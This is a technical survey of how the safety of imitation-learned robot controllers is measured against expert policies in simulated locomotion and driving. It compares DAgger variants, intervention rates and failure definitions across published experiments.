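# Measuring the safety of imitation-learned robot controllers against an expert policy in simulated locomotion and driving

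## Imitation learning, the simulators and the systems under test

Imitation learning is a family of methods for building a controller from examples. An expert performs a task, a computer records what the expert does in each situation, and a training procedure fits a new controller, usually a neural network, to make the same choices. The expert may be a person or a piece of software. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists model-predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem again at every step, alongside human demonstrations. Engineers copy a software expert because the copy runs faster, or because the original depends on information that only a simulator can provide.

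Much of this work takes place in simulation, where a crash does no physical harm, and researchers often conclude that the learned controller is as safe as its expert. The meaning of that conclusion depends on a few definitions.

### States, actions and episodes

A simulator advances in discrete time steps. The *state* is the complete description of the simulated world at one step, including every position and velocity and, in driving, the lanes and other cars. The *observation* is the part of the state that the controller receives, possibly with noise. The driving controller in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), for example, receives only the image from a front-facing camera. The *action* is the controller's command for that step, such as a steering angle or a set of joint torques.

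A *policy* is a rule that turns observations into actions. It can be deterministic, giving one action for each input, or stochastic, giving a probability for each possible action. The *expert* is the policy to imitate and the standard for judging the result. The *learner*, which several papers call the novice, is the policy trained to imitate the expert. The two can receive different inputs, as when Zhang and Cho's expert, a rule-based driver, reads the true state directly from the simulator. That state is *privileged information* because the learner doesn't receive it.

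An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a time limit or an earlier termination. At each step the simulator pays a number called the reward, and the *return* is the sum of these over the episode. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the probability of a whole run as a product:

P(run) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

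Here s is a state, a an action, π the policy and p the simulator's dynamics. Because the policy enters at every step, replacing the expert's π with a slightly different one also changes the probabilities of all later states, even though the simulator is the same.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation. It applies supervised learning to the expert's record, with each state as the input and the expert's action as the label. Zhang and Cho's version minimises the squared distance between the learner's action and the expert's, averaged over the recorded observations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the equivalent method for a stochastic policy, which is to adjust the network to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

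The average runs over states that the expert visited, but once the learner takes control, it acts in states that it reaches itself. The difference between these two distributions is called *covariate shift*, and it tends to grow as the learner makes errors. Suppose the expert always kept a car in the middle of the lane. If the learner steers slightly too far left, the camera shows the road from an angle that is rare in the training data. The next steering command is then less reliable, so the car drifts further and the images become even less like the training data. Zhang and Cho attribute the first error to several causes, including imperfect training, randomness in the simulator and observations that omit part of the state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) adds flawed demonstrations as a cause, because a learner that copies them perfectly also copies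 their flaws.

To see how large the effect can get, suppose the learner picks a wrong action once in 1,000 steps on the expert's own states. *Open-loop evaluation* scores the learner's predictions on recorded states without letting them change what happens next, so it would find an average of one error per 1,000-step episode. *Closed-loop evaluation* lets the same learner's actions determine the states that follow. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake, and every later action is wrong too. About 63% of episodes then contain a mistake, and the average episode has 368 wrong steps.

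Real learners often recover, so the assumption is pessimistic, but the pattern does appear in experiments. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used human demonstrations to train a controller to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track where the kart could fall off at any point. More demonstration laps did not reduce the cloned controller's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone would end up pressed against an obstacle, a position missing from its data, and stay there.

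Behaviour cloning can still be useful. Ross and colleagues' worst case, in which the cloned policy's shortfall against the expert grows with the square of the episode length, is an upper bound that particular tasks may never approach. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) cites later theory with a much milder dependence on length under suitable assumptions. *Physical AI* also reports tasks that policies learned from recorded human demonstrations could solve and the competing reinforcement-learning methods (which learn by trial and error from reward) could not. A cloned controller may well be safe, but its error on the expert's data is weak evidence of whether it is.

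### DAgger

If the trouble is that the expert never demonstrated the states the learner gets into, an obvious remedy is to go to those states and ask. Ross and colleagues turned this into a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Each round has four steps:

1. Run a mixture of the two policies in the simulator. At each time step the expert's action goes through with probability β, and otherwise the learner's does.
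2. Label every visited state with the action the expert would take there, whichever policy was in control at that moment.
3. Add these labelled states to all the data from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain the learner on the whole collection, usually lower β, and start again.

The first round normally has β = 1, so it is plain behaviour cloning. After that, β might halve each round, so that the expert controls half the steps in round two and a quarter in round three, or it might drop straight to zero. At the end, the procedure returns whichever round's learner did best in validation.

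On the kart track, DAgger's learner almost never fell after 5 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, and did not fall at all after 15 rounds. Cloning fell far more often with the same amount of data, though the comparison covers only one track and a limited number of laps. DAgger also beat the other methods in Mario, but its best learner covered an average of 3,030 units of distance on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, roughly 70% of the way. A simple controller may not be able to do what the expert does, even when it is trained on the right states.

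DAgger has two drawbacks that matter for safety work. The expert has to label every state, and Zhang and Cho point out that a human does this badly when the car is not responding to their own steering. The procedure also puts a half-trained learner in control of the vehicle during data collection. SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's own variant, and its successors address these problems by changing the rule for who acts. *PredActor* (2026), which trains a controller for humanoid robots, usefully distinguishes such methods by who visits the state, who supplies the label, and whether the sample goes into the training set. In behaviour cloning the expert both visits and labels the states, while in DAgger the mixture of expert and learner visits them and the expert labels them. *PredActor* itself still uses the 2010 idea, since it starts expert runs from states that the learner reached and trains on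 the result.

### The simulators

Most of the locomotion tests use MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies in contact with the ground. They run it through Gymnasium, a public library that gives simulated tasks a common programming interface. The robot in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* task is a flat figure of nine parts that runs in a vertical plane. *Hopper* has one leg, *Walker2D* has two, and *Humanoid* is a three-dimensional body with arms.

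All four reward forward speed and deduct a little for large torques. A cheetah that runs at 5 metres per second with every torque command at half its limit receives 5 − 0.15 = 4.85 per step, or 4,850 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The other three also give a fixed bonus for each step in which the body stays within set limits, and by default their episodes end when the body leaves those limits. The cheetah's episodes always run to the time limit.

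Falls per episode are hard to compare across tasks because a thousand-step episode lasts 50 simulated seconds for the cheetah, 15 for the humanoid and 8 for the hopper and the walker. Results are also hard to compare across versions of a task. For example, the walker's feet had unequal friction up to version 4 and equal friction in version 5.

The driving tests vary more. TORCS is a car-racing simulator light enough to run on an ordinary workstation. A Dubins car is an idealised vehicle that moves at constant speed and has a minimum turning radius. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) used one in a task where the car had to leave a room 100 metres square through a 20-metre exit. Their expert had the car's exact position and heading, while the learner had only noisy distance readings. CARLA is an open-source simulator of town driving, with traffic and pedestrians.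 MetaDrive assembles road layouts automatically from a set of blocks, so an evaluator can test on roads absent from training.

| Test bed | What the controller receives | What it commands |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers: positions, angles and velocities of the body parts | 6 joint torques |
| Hopper | 11 numbers of the same kind | 3 joint torques |
| Walker2D | 17 numbers of the same kind | 6 joint torques |
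| Humanoid | 348 numbers, including mass distribution and contact forces | 17 joint torques |
| TORCS, as Zhang and Cho used it | Front-camera image | Steering angle; brake on or off |
| Dubins car, as Menda and colleagues used it | 100 noisy lidar (laser range) distances | Rate of turn |
| CARLA | Typically camera images and speed, often lidar too | Steering, throttle and brake |
| MetaDrive | By default, the car's own motion, its route and simulated lidar | Steering; one number for throttle or brake |

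The experimenter, more than the simulator, determines the inputs listed in the driving rows. Earlier TORCS studies mostly gave the controller radar readings instead of images, and Menda and colleagues ran a second version of HalfCheetah with noise added only to the learner's observations. Knowing that a result comes from TORCS or HalfCheetah is therefore not enough to tell how hard the learner's job was compared with the expert's.

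### Three systems and one ambiguous claim

An evaluator can put the expert alone, the learner alone, or a *combined system* in control of the same simulated car. The expert sets the standard, though it may occasionally crash. In a combined system, the learner and expert share control, and a rule decides at every step whose action the simulator carries out. DAgger's mixture is a combined system whose rule is a weighted coin flip. Driving software and a safety driver who takes the wheel when it makes a mistake also form a combined system.

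Suppose an evaluator runs the expert, the learner and the combined system for 1,000 episodes each from the same starting positions, having declared in advance that leaving the road is the *failure event*. The expert fails in 10 episodes, the learner in 120 and the combined system in 12, so their estimated *failure probabilities* are 1%, 12% and 1.2%. Subtracting the expert's figure gives an *excess failure probability* of 11 percentage points for the learner and 0.2 for the combined system. The expert's action replaced the learner's in 30% of the combined system's steps, which is its *intervention rate*. The evaluator could fairly describe the combined system as being as safe as the expert, but the learner on its own is much less safe.

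Someone who collects data on a physical robot should look at the combined system's figure, because that system controls the robot during training. Anyone who plans to ship the learner without a supervisor needs the learner's own figure, even if the combined result is good. The combined system can also fail more often than the expert does alone, because the expert may have to take over in a state that it would never have entered and cannot get out of.

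Published papers report the combined system and the learner separately, though the labels can mislead. Menda and colleagues call the average return of the combined system "safety performance" and that of the learner alone "learning performance". In their HalfCheetah experiment, they describe behaviour cloning as perfectly safe but find that it learns poorly. Both statements are correct, because only the expert acts when that method's safety is measured. The safety plot therefore shows the expert's performance and is not evidence that the cloned network is safe.

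The definition of failure varies just as much. Ross and colleagues counted falls per lap, Zhang and Cho measured laps without a crash and damage to the car, and Menda and colleagues used lost reward. The comparison with the expert also varies. It can use the *discrepancy* (the distance between the two policies' actions in the same state), the difference in return, or the excess failure probability. A learner can pass on one of these measures and fail on another. The claim that a learner is as safe as its expert therefore has no definite meaning until we know which system was in control, what counted as a failure, and how the learner's result was compared with the expert's.

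## How the DAgger variants defined safety and what their experiments showed

DAgger's coin flip does not depend on the action the learner is about to take. With β at 0.3, the simulator carries out the learner's action in 70% of steps, even when that action would steer the car into a wall. The later variants keep DAgger's cycle of driving, labelling and retraining but replace the coin flip with a *gate*, a rule that gives the expert control only in certain states. Software applies the rule in robot-gated methods, while in human-gated methods a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit.

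A gate can be useful both during training and after deployment. *Training-time safety* concerns accidents while the learner is still collecting data, so it is a property of the combined system. *Deployment safety* concerns the controller used afterwards, which may be the learner alone, or the combined system if the gate stays in place and an expert is available whenever the robot runs.

### Agreement with the expert

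In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho count a state as safe if the squared difference between the learner's steering command and the expert's is at most 0.0025. Steering commands in their setup run from −1 to 1, so the largest safe difference is 0.05, or 2.5% of the full range. The definition ignores braking, which the learner also controls. If the expert brakes for a slower car while steering straight ahead, and the learner steers straight ahead without braking, the state counts as safe until the learner hits the car.

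Measuring the discrepancy directly would require the expert's action at every step. To consult the expert less often, Zhang and Cho trained a second network, the *safety policy*, to predict from the learner's own image features whether the discrepancy would exceed the threshold. In states where it predicts a large discrepancy, the expert drives, and only those states go into the next round's training data. Zhang and Cho set the threshold at 0.0025 so that about 20% of the initial training examples would count as unsafe. The threshold therefore depends on how accurate the first learner was, and was not based on crashes.

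Zhang and Cho used ten TORCS tracks, seven for training and three for testing. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 training examples. Plain DAgger added the same number each round, picked at random from as many as 390,000. Each controller then drove up to three laps of each test track, with and without other cars, and the run ended if the car left the track. Zhang and Cho recorded two driving outcomes, laps completed and damage per lap from bumping into other cars. They also measured the learner's distance from the expert as the mean squared steering error while the learner drove.

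The first learner, trained only by supervised learning, drove poorly on its own, but the car drove perfectly when the safety policy switched control between the learner and the expert. In this setup, the expert drove 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% of the time with traffic.

The perfect score measures the learner and the expert together, so it doesn't show that the learner is safe 93% of the time. Judging by Zhang and Cho's sample frames, the safety policy mostly flagged other cars and the entries to sharp bends, so the expert probably drove when the learner was most likely to crash. The expert also affected the other 93%, because each time it handed back control, the learner resumed from a position the expert had chosen. The score also depends on an expert that reads the true state from the simulator and can take over within one time step, a thirtieth of a second. In one further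 run, Zhang and Cho had the safety policy predict the discrepancy a second ahead, which would give a human driver some warning, and they saw a similar trend.

Zhang and Cho describe SafeDAgger's learner itself as perfect after the third round of training, and it reached that level much faster than plain DAgger's learner did. The result is encouraging, but it is based on at most nine laps in each traffic condition, which is too few to rule out an occasional crash.

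### The combined system's return

DropoutDAgger measured safety over whole episodes instead of single actions. Menda and colleagues call a method safe if the combined system's average return is on par with the expert's when it acts alone. They set no numerical margin for "on par" and judged it from curves that average 50 episodes per point. Return reflects the whole episode, but it can hide falls.

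Their gate uses *dropout*, a technique that switches off a random part of a neural network each time it computes an output. With dropout left on, the learner gives a slightly different action every time it processes the same observation. The actions cluster together in states that resemble the training data and spread out in unfamiliar ones. At each step the gate does the following:

1. Compute N actions from the learner, each with a different random part switched off.
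2. Draw a ball of radius τ around the expert's action and find the share of the N actions that fall inside it.
3. If the share is at least p, carry out the average of the learner's actions. Otherwise carry out the expert's.

For example, with N = 10 and p = 0.6, the learner acts if seven of the ten actions fall inside the ball. If only four do and the other six are scattered on both sides, the expert acts, even though the learner's average action may be almost identical to the expert's. A rule that compared only the average with the expert's action would let the learner act in both cases.

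Menda and colleagues used such a rule for comparison, calling it SafeDAgger\* because it applies Zhang and Cho's idea with the expert's true action in place of a prediction. A grid search gave them τ = 0.3 and p = 0.6 for DropoutDAgger, and τ = 0.6 for SafeDAgger\*. A grid search tries many settings, including some that turn out to be too loose. This does little harm in simulation, but on a physical robot the search itself could cause the accidents the gate is meant to prevent. The results therefore describe each rule with a threshold already tuned to work well.

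The HalfCheetah expert was a network trained with reinforcement learning. DropoutDAgger's combined system matched the expert's return, while the combined systems using the coin flip and SafeDAgger\* fell short. DropoutDAgger's learner also improved about as fast as the other methods' learners. With noisy observations (standard deviation 0.1), every method's learner did worse. Only DropoutDAgger and plain cloning, in which the expert does all the acting, kept the return at the expert's level.

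The methods ranked differently in the Dubins car task, where the errors in the learner's distance readings had a standard deviation of 10 metres or more. DropoutDAgger again matched the expert's return during training and produced the best learner. SafeDAgger\* also matched the expert, which it had failed to do in HalfCheetah, but its learner was worse than DropoutDAgger's. The same discrepancy rule was safe in one task and unsafe in the other, and two tasks are too few to tell which result is typical.

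Menda and colleagues also varied DropoutDAgger's settings on the Dubins car. Every setting was perfectly safe during training, but with a small τ or a large p, the expert acted so often that the learner ended up no better than one trained by behavior cloning. The combined system can easily be safe during training if the learner hardly ever acts, so its return means little without the learner's own return.

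### Discrepancy and doubt

A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, split the gate into two conditions. They replaced dropout with an *ensemble*, a group of networks that each learn the task separately. The average of the networks' actions is the learner's action, and the variance among them is its doubt. The learner acts only if both conditions hold:

- Discrepancy rule: ‖learner's average action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ
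- Doubt rule: variance of the learner's action ≤ χ

The doubt rule assumes that a careful expert stays well away from danger, so states missing from its data are more likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues point out that this fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to danger to reach its goal. If a thousand demonstrations go through the same narrow gap, the driving policy's doubt will be low there, even though the gap is still dangerous.

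They first compared the two rules on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Its state is just an angle and a speed of rotation, so they could map each rule's *permitted set*, the states in which the rule lets the learner act. In each training round they adjusted τ and χ until both permitted sets covered the same share of the map. The doubt rule's set clustered around the states that the expert had labelled. The discrepancy rule's set was scattered across the map, and much of it lay in regions without training data.

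The scatter comes from chance agreement. Suppose that in some region without data the correct torque rises from −0.5 to 0.5 as the angle increases, while the learner's torque falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The learner has the relationship backwards, but the two lines cross in the middle, where the discrepancy is zero. Because the discrepancy rule depends only on the current pair of actions, it permits the learner to act there. Menda and colleagues found that such states were often dangerous.

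A second pendulum experiment, in an appendix, has the clearest definition of failure in either of their papers. The expert's motor is too weak to rescue the pendulum from some positions, so they counted a run as a failure if the pendulum left the set of states from which the expert could still balance it. This definition suits a combined system because handing control to the expert no longer helps beyond that boundary. They fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six training rounds 30 times. With χ = 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures in these 180 runs. The discrepancy rule had failures at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05. The stricter value reduced failures but slowed learning.

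At those settings, the discrepancy rule's permitted set was many times larger than the doubt rule's. The doubt rule may have had no failures partly because it let the learner act in fewer states. Its learner could still balance the pendulum from more starting positions by the end, so the extra caution did not hold back learning. The maps with permitted sets of equal size remove this difference between the rules, but they show only the first three rounds of one experiment.

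Menda and colleagues had "no strict notion of safety" for HalfCheetah, so they assumed that a high-scoring combined system was avoiding states that could be considered failures. They trained for seven rounds, with one new episode of at most 100 steps in each, and repeated every setting 100 times. For each setting, they added up the average scores from the seven rounds, separately for the combined system and the learner alone. Plotting one total against the other gives a trade-off curve, because a looser threshold tends to give the learner more useful data but lower the combined system's score.

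For the same loss in the combined system's score, the doubt rule produced a better learner than the discrepancy rule did. Applying both rules together always raised the combined system's score, and at τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05 it also slightly improved the learner. The experiment was repeated 100 times, so the results are decent evidence that doubt is the more useful signal for training in this one task. They don't show how often the cheetah ended up on its back. The totals are also a poor guide to the final learner's performance, because a learner that improves early and then stalls can have the same total as one that starts slowly and ends higher.

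The thresholds in the two papers are not directly comparable, because the 2017 paper applies τ to the distance between the two actions and the 2018 paper applies it to the square of that distance. SafeDAgger\*'s 0.6 in the 2017 paper therefore corresponds to 0.36 in the 2018 paper, which is stricter than the 0.5 used there. The 2018 settings for HalfCheetah ran from 0.2 to 5, which are distances of about 0.45 to 2.24. Zhang and Cho also use the square, so their 0.0025 is a distance of 0.05, but it applies to a single steering command and does not show what would be strict for a robot with six torques.

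### A person at the switch

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) replaced the automatic gate with a human driver who decides when to take over. The learner drives until the person judges that the car is in an unsafe state. The person then steers it back to safety without interruption and returns control, and only these recoveries go into the training data. One reason for this design is that people drive worse when control switches rapidly back and forth, because the car seems to respond late to the wheel.

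During training, a state is safe if the driver thinks it is. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly enough. They tested the trained learner with nobody to intervene and measured its failures as collisions and road departures per metre. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, with an obstacle about every 30 metres.

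In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started with a learner cloned from 10,000 expert labels, then ran five more rounds of up to 2,000 labels each. They tested every intermediate learner on the same eight obstacle layouts. HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than plain DAgger or further cloning. DAgger's learner became erratic in the later rounds, when the human had control less often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering lag made the human's labels worse, but they did not test this separately.

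They also gave a way to choose the doubt threshold, which EnsembleDAgger had not done. They recorded the learner's doubt each time the driver took over, and set the threshold to the average doubt over the last quarter of these takeovers. Then they started the trained learner in states with doubt above and below the threshold. All of these states were difficult, with an obstacle less than 8 metres ahead in each lane.

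| Learner's doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

This is better evidence for doubt as a safety measure than the cheetah's scores, because it links doubt to collisions when the learner drives alone. Even below the doubt threshold, though, the learner was far from safe, hitting something about once every 1.6 kilometres from these difficult starts.

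Kelly and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real car with simulated obstacles. The behavioral cloning policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. Judging by the rates, the first two policies each drove only about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that so little data has limited statistical significance, and a difference of one collision could easily be due to chance.

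### What an intervention rate leaves out

Zhang and Cho's figures of 7.11% and 10.81% are intervention rates. A low rate may mean that the learner performs well or that the gate misses unsafe situations, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of failures.

The intervention rate also doesn't reflect how the interventions are spread out. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) measures the supervisor's burden as L × (number of switches between robot and human) + (number of human actions), where L is the time a switch takes, in units of one action. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches, so the burden is 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each involve 4 switches, so the burden is 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, although the intervention rate is the same.

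SafeDAgger tends to switch control between the learner and the expert too often, because it uses the same threshold for taking control from the learner and for giving it back, and the discrepancy can hover around that threshold. Like SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger calls the expert when the predicted discrepancy is high, but it returns control only when the actual discrepancy has dropped below a second, lower threshold. It also adds noise to the expert's actions so that the training data cover more states.

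Hoque and colleagues compared the methods in HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant (a four-legged MuJoCo robot), with a reinforcement-learning policy as the expert. LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger in the three tasks, respectively. After each training round, they also tested the learner for ten episodes without interventions. Across three training runs, LazyDAgger's learner matched or beat the others on reward, but the researchers did not count falls.

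In a small trial, the gate stayed on after training while a physical robot tried to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth. The learner alone never succeeded in ten attempts. It succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's gate and eight times with LazyDAgger's. However, the human carried out 48% of the actions under LazyDAgger's gate (43 of 90), compared with 24% under SafeDAgger's (34 of 142). LazyDAgger's two failures occurred because its gate did not call the human even though the discrepancy was large.

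*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the same group's next method, lets the supervisor set an intervention budget. Its gate calls the human if the state is novel, which it again measures by an ensemble's variance, or if the state is *risky*. To measure risk, a separate network estimates the learner's chance of completing the task from the current state. This is closer to a failure probability than either discrepancy or doubt, and it can flag a bottleneck even when the state is familiar. But the estimate discounts success that lies further in the future. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for instance, certain success 100 steps away would count as 0.37, so the estimate can rank states by risk but isn't a probability of failure.

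"Intervention rate" also needs a definition every time, because it can mean how often interventions begin or the share of time steps under human control. For ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues used the first meaning when they set a budget of 1% and measured 1.15% for switches due to novelty and 0.79% for those due to risk. Once the human had control they kept it for a while, and in successful training episodes they supplied about 44 of 104 actions, which is 42% of time steps.

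### The learner without its supervisor

The same ThriftyDAgger study provides the clearest comparison of the two kinds of deployment, though in a task outside locomotion and driving. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. After training, Hoque and colleagues tested each learner for 100 episodes alone and then for 20 episodes with a human whom the method's gate could call in. With HG-DAgger, the human chose when to step in instead.

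| Method | Successes, learner alone | Successes with interventions | Human's share of actions in successful episodes with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 of 100 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 20% |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 12% |
| HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20% |

SafeDAgger succeeded 85% of the time with a human available, but its learner succeeded only 24% of the time alone. That gap is far too large to be chance, even though the tests with a human covered only 20 episodes. Alone, SafeDAgger's learner only tied with cloning, although Hoque and colleagues write that all the interactive methods substantially outperformed it. The ranking of the methods also depends on whether a human can intervene. LazyDAgger's learner succeeded twice as often as SafeDAgger's when each worked alone,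 but SafeDAgger did better with interventions, perhaps because it triggered them more often. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 episodes with a human on call, but its learner failed in 27 of 100 without one.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) return to driving in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. They object that a fixed doubt threshold keeps calling the expert in states the learner has already mastered. Their method, AIM, trains a network to score the learner's proposed action. The training target is −1 for the expert's own action and +1 for a learner's action that differs from it by more than a set amount. A further training step passes high scores back to the states that lead up to a disagreement, so the gate can call the expert before it happens. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions are labelled +1 and the calls become rarer. AIM still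 uses Zhang and Cho's idea of safety, since the labels depend only on the distance between the learner's action and the expert's.

Each method had a budget of 2,000 *expert-involved steps*, meaning steps that the expert has to monitor. In HG-DAgger the expert watches all the time, so training lasted only 2,000 steps, and the expert acted in about 900 of them. AIM involves the expert only when its gate triggers, so it could train for 7,700 steps, with the expert acting in 1,900, an intervention rate of 24%. The budget sensibly holds the expert's attention equal across methods, but it leaves their data unequal, because AIM's learner had about twice as many expert actions to imitate.

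After training, Cai and colleagues tested the learner without the expert on MetaDrive roads not used in training. They trained each method five times and ran 50 episodes per trained learner. AIM's learner reached its destination in 82% of episodes, compared with 58% to 62% for the other interactive methods and 33% for behaviour cloning. These figures use the best checkpoint (saved version of the network) from each training run, so they probably somewhat overstate every method's performance.

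The expert reached the destination in only 84% of episodes. If every episode that misses the destination counts as a failure, the expert failed 16% of the time and the learner 18%, an excess of 2 percentage points. Success rates varied by 5 or 6 points between runs, so the data can't show whether the learner is worse. They do support the claim that AIM came close to its expert with little supervision, but with an expert that fails this often, that doesn't establish that AIM is safe.

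Cai and colleagues also looked separately at *safety-critical* states, which they describe as sudden brakes or sharp turns. Their formula counts any state in which the combined size of the expert's steering and throttle commands exceeds 0.5, so it includes strong acceleration on an empty road but excludes a gentle correction beside a barrier. AIM's learner came to agree with the expert in these states sooner than the learners from EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the formula selected only dangerous states.

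The expert in all of these experiments was a trained neural network, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of human trials as a limitation. A human supervisor would take longer to intervene and could lose concentration, so AIM's results with one could be worse.

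## Choosing the failure to count: falls, crashes, constraint cost or lost reward

An evaluator has to decide what counts as a failure before comparing a learner with its expert. Most published definitions use a set of forbidden states, the simulator's rule for ending an episode, a running total of penalties, or a drop in return. The choice of definition can change which of two policies ranks as safer.

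### Failure sets

The most direct definition names the states that must never occur. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, write this *failure set* as

L = {x : l(x) ≤ 0}

where x is the state and l is a function that the evaluator chooses. For a robot moving among obstacles, l(x) can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a negative sign once the robot is inside it. An episode contains a failure event if the smallest value of l along the way is zero or less. That smallest value is worth keeping, because it separates a robot that missed an obstacle by 2 centimetres from one that missed it by 2 metres.

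A failure set covers only the dangers someone thought to include. If l measures only the distance to obstacles, a four-legged robot falling over in open space doesn't count as a failure.

The set also leaves out states in which failure is certain but hasn't happened yet. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If a wall blocks the whole road 30 metres ahead, l(x) is still 30 even though the car is certain to crash. An episode that reaches its time limit at that moment counts as safe.

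Control engineers deal with this by computing a smaller set of safe states. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) use the *maximal control invariant set*, which contains every state from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits forever. The car in the example has already left this set. Menda and colleagues drew the boundary in their pendulum test similarly, around the states from which the expert could still balance the rod. The maximal control invariant set is hard to compute. Qiu and colleagues note that the standard exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, does not scale beyond five or six state dimensions, and even the hopper's observation has 11 numbers.

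### What studies with explicit failure sets found

Qiu and colleagues used the failure set to decide which demonstrations to collect. While the expert controls the robot, a program disturbs each command to push the robot towards the failure set. The program finds the disturbance by simulating hundreds of futures from the current state. The training data pair each state with the expert's undisturbed command, so the learner gets examples of recovery from dangerous positions.

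Qiu and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk past cylindrical obstacles. They trained each method ten times and ran 20 episodes per trained network. Their learner collided less often than a behaviour-cloned one at every size of training set, but with 80 demonstrations it still collided in about 25% of episodes. Raising the limit on disturbances during the demonstrations from 30% to 50% and then 70% of the maximum command lowered the collision rate from 37% to 34% and then 19%. They warn that too large a disturbance pushes the robot into states from which the expert can't recover, which makes the demonstrations less useful.

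They also flew a small drone through obstacles. Each run ended when the drone reached the 4-metre mark, which counted as a success, or when it crashed or timed out. In simulation, their learner had a "safety rate" of 73% over 100 starting positions, compared with 41% for behaviour cloning. On the physical drone, their learner completed 9 of 12 runs, compared with 3 of 12 for behaviour cloning.

These rates count completed runs, so a run can lower the rate without a crash. Qiu and colleagues report the clone's 3 completed runs out of 12 as a safety rate of 25%. They also saw the cloned drone retreat from an obstacle and then fly backwards indefinitely, even after a gap had opened. Such a run lowers the safety rate even though the drone has not entered the failure set. The improvement therefore probably reflects both fewer crashes and fewer crash-free runs that the drone failed to complete.

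Cao and Borrelli's racing study, from October 2026, defines a constraint violation more exactly, as a simulated car being more than 0.55 metres to the side of its reference line or having a heading more than 90 degrees off. Their training method alternates an ordinary imitation step with a block of up to eight safety steps. In each safety step, a *safety filter* finds the closest action to the network's own that it can certify as safe, and training moves the network towards that action. To certify an action, the filter predicts what would happen if the car took it and then braked while steering back to the centreline. After training, the network drives without the filter.

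| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Average lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the safety filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Plain imitation of the expert | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Plain imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a penalty for unsafe actions, at its best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
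| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The drop from 15% to 1% is large and came with no loss of speed. It also held up fairly well over repeated training, since four of the six runs had no violations and the other two had five and two. A learner that copied an expert that never left the track still violated the constraints in 6.7% of episodes.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the training data. All the learners collected their data with DAgger, so the states in the data depended on how the half-trained learner drove. Cao and Borrelli took the final data from a run with a fixed block of seven safety steps and trained a new network on them by plain imitation. This new network had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for a network trained on data from a plain run.

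The lap times in the table include only laps the car completed before its first violation, so a car that drives three fast laps and then leaves the track adds three fast laps to the average. Lap time is a good check that a safe policy isn't simply slow, but it contains almost no information about safety.

### The simulator's termination rule

Many simulators already stop an episode when something goes wrong, so counting early stops is an easy way to count failures:

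failure if T < T_max

where T is the step at which the episode ended and T_max is the time limit. In driving, the formula needs an exception for cars that arrive early.

Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid each have a rule for when Gymnasium calls the body "unhealthy". The Farama Foundation's documentation for the hopper requires its height to stay above 0.7, its body's angle between −0.2 and 0.2 radians, and the other numbers in its state between −100 and 100. The Ant task also has a permitted height range, which the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises users to set to suit their robot.

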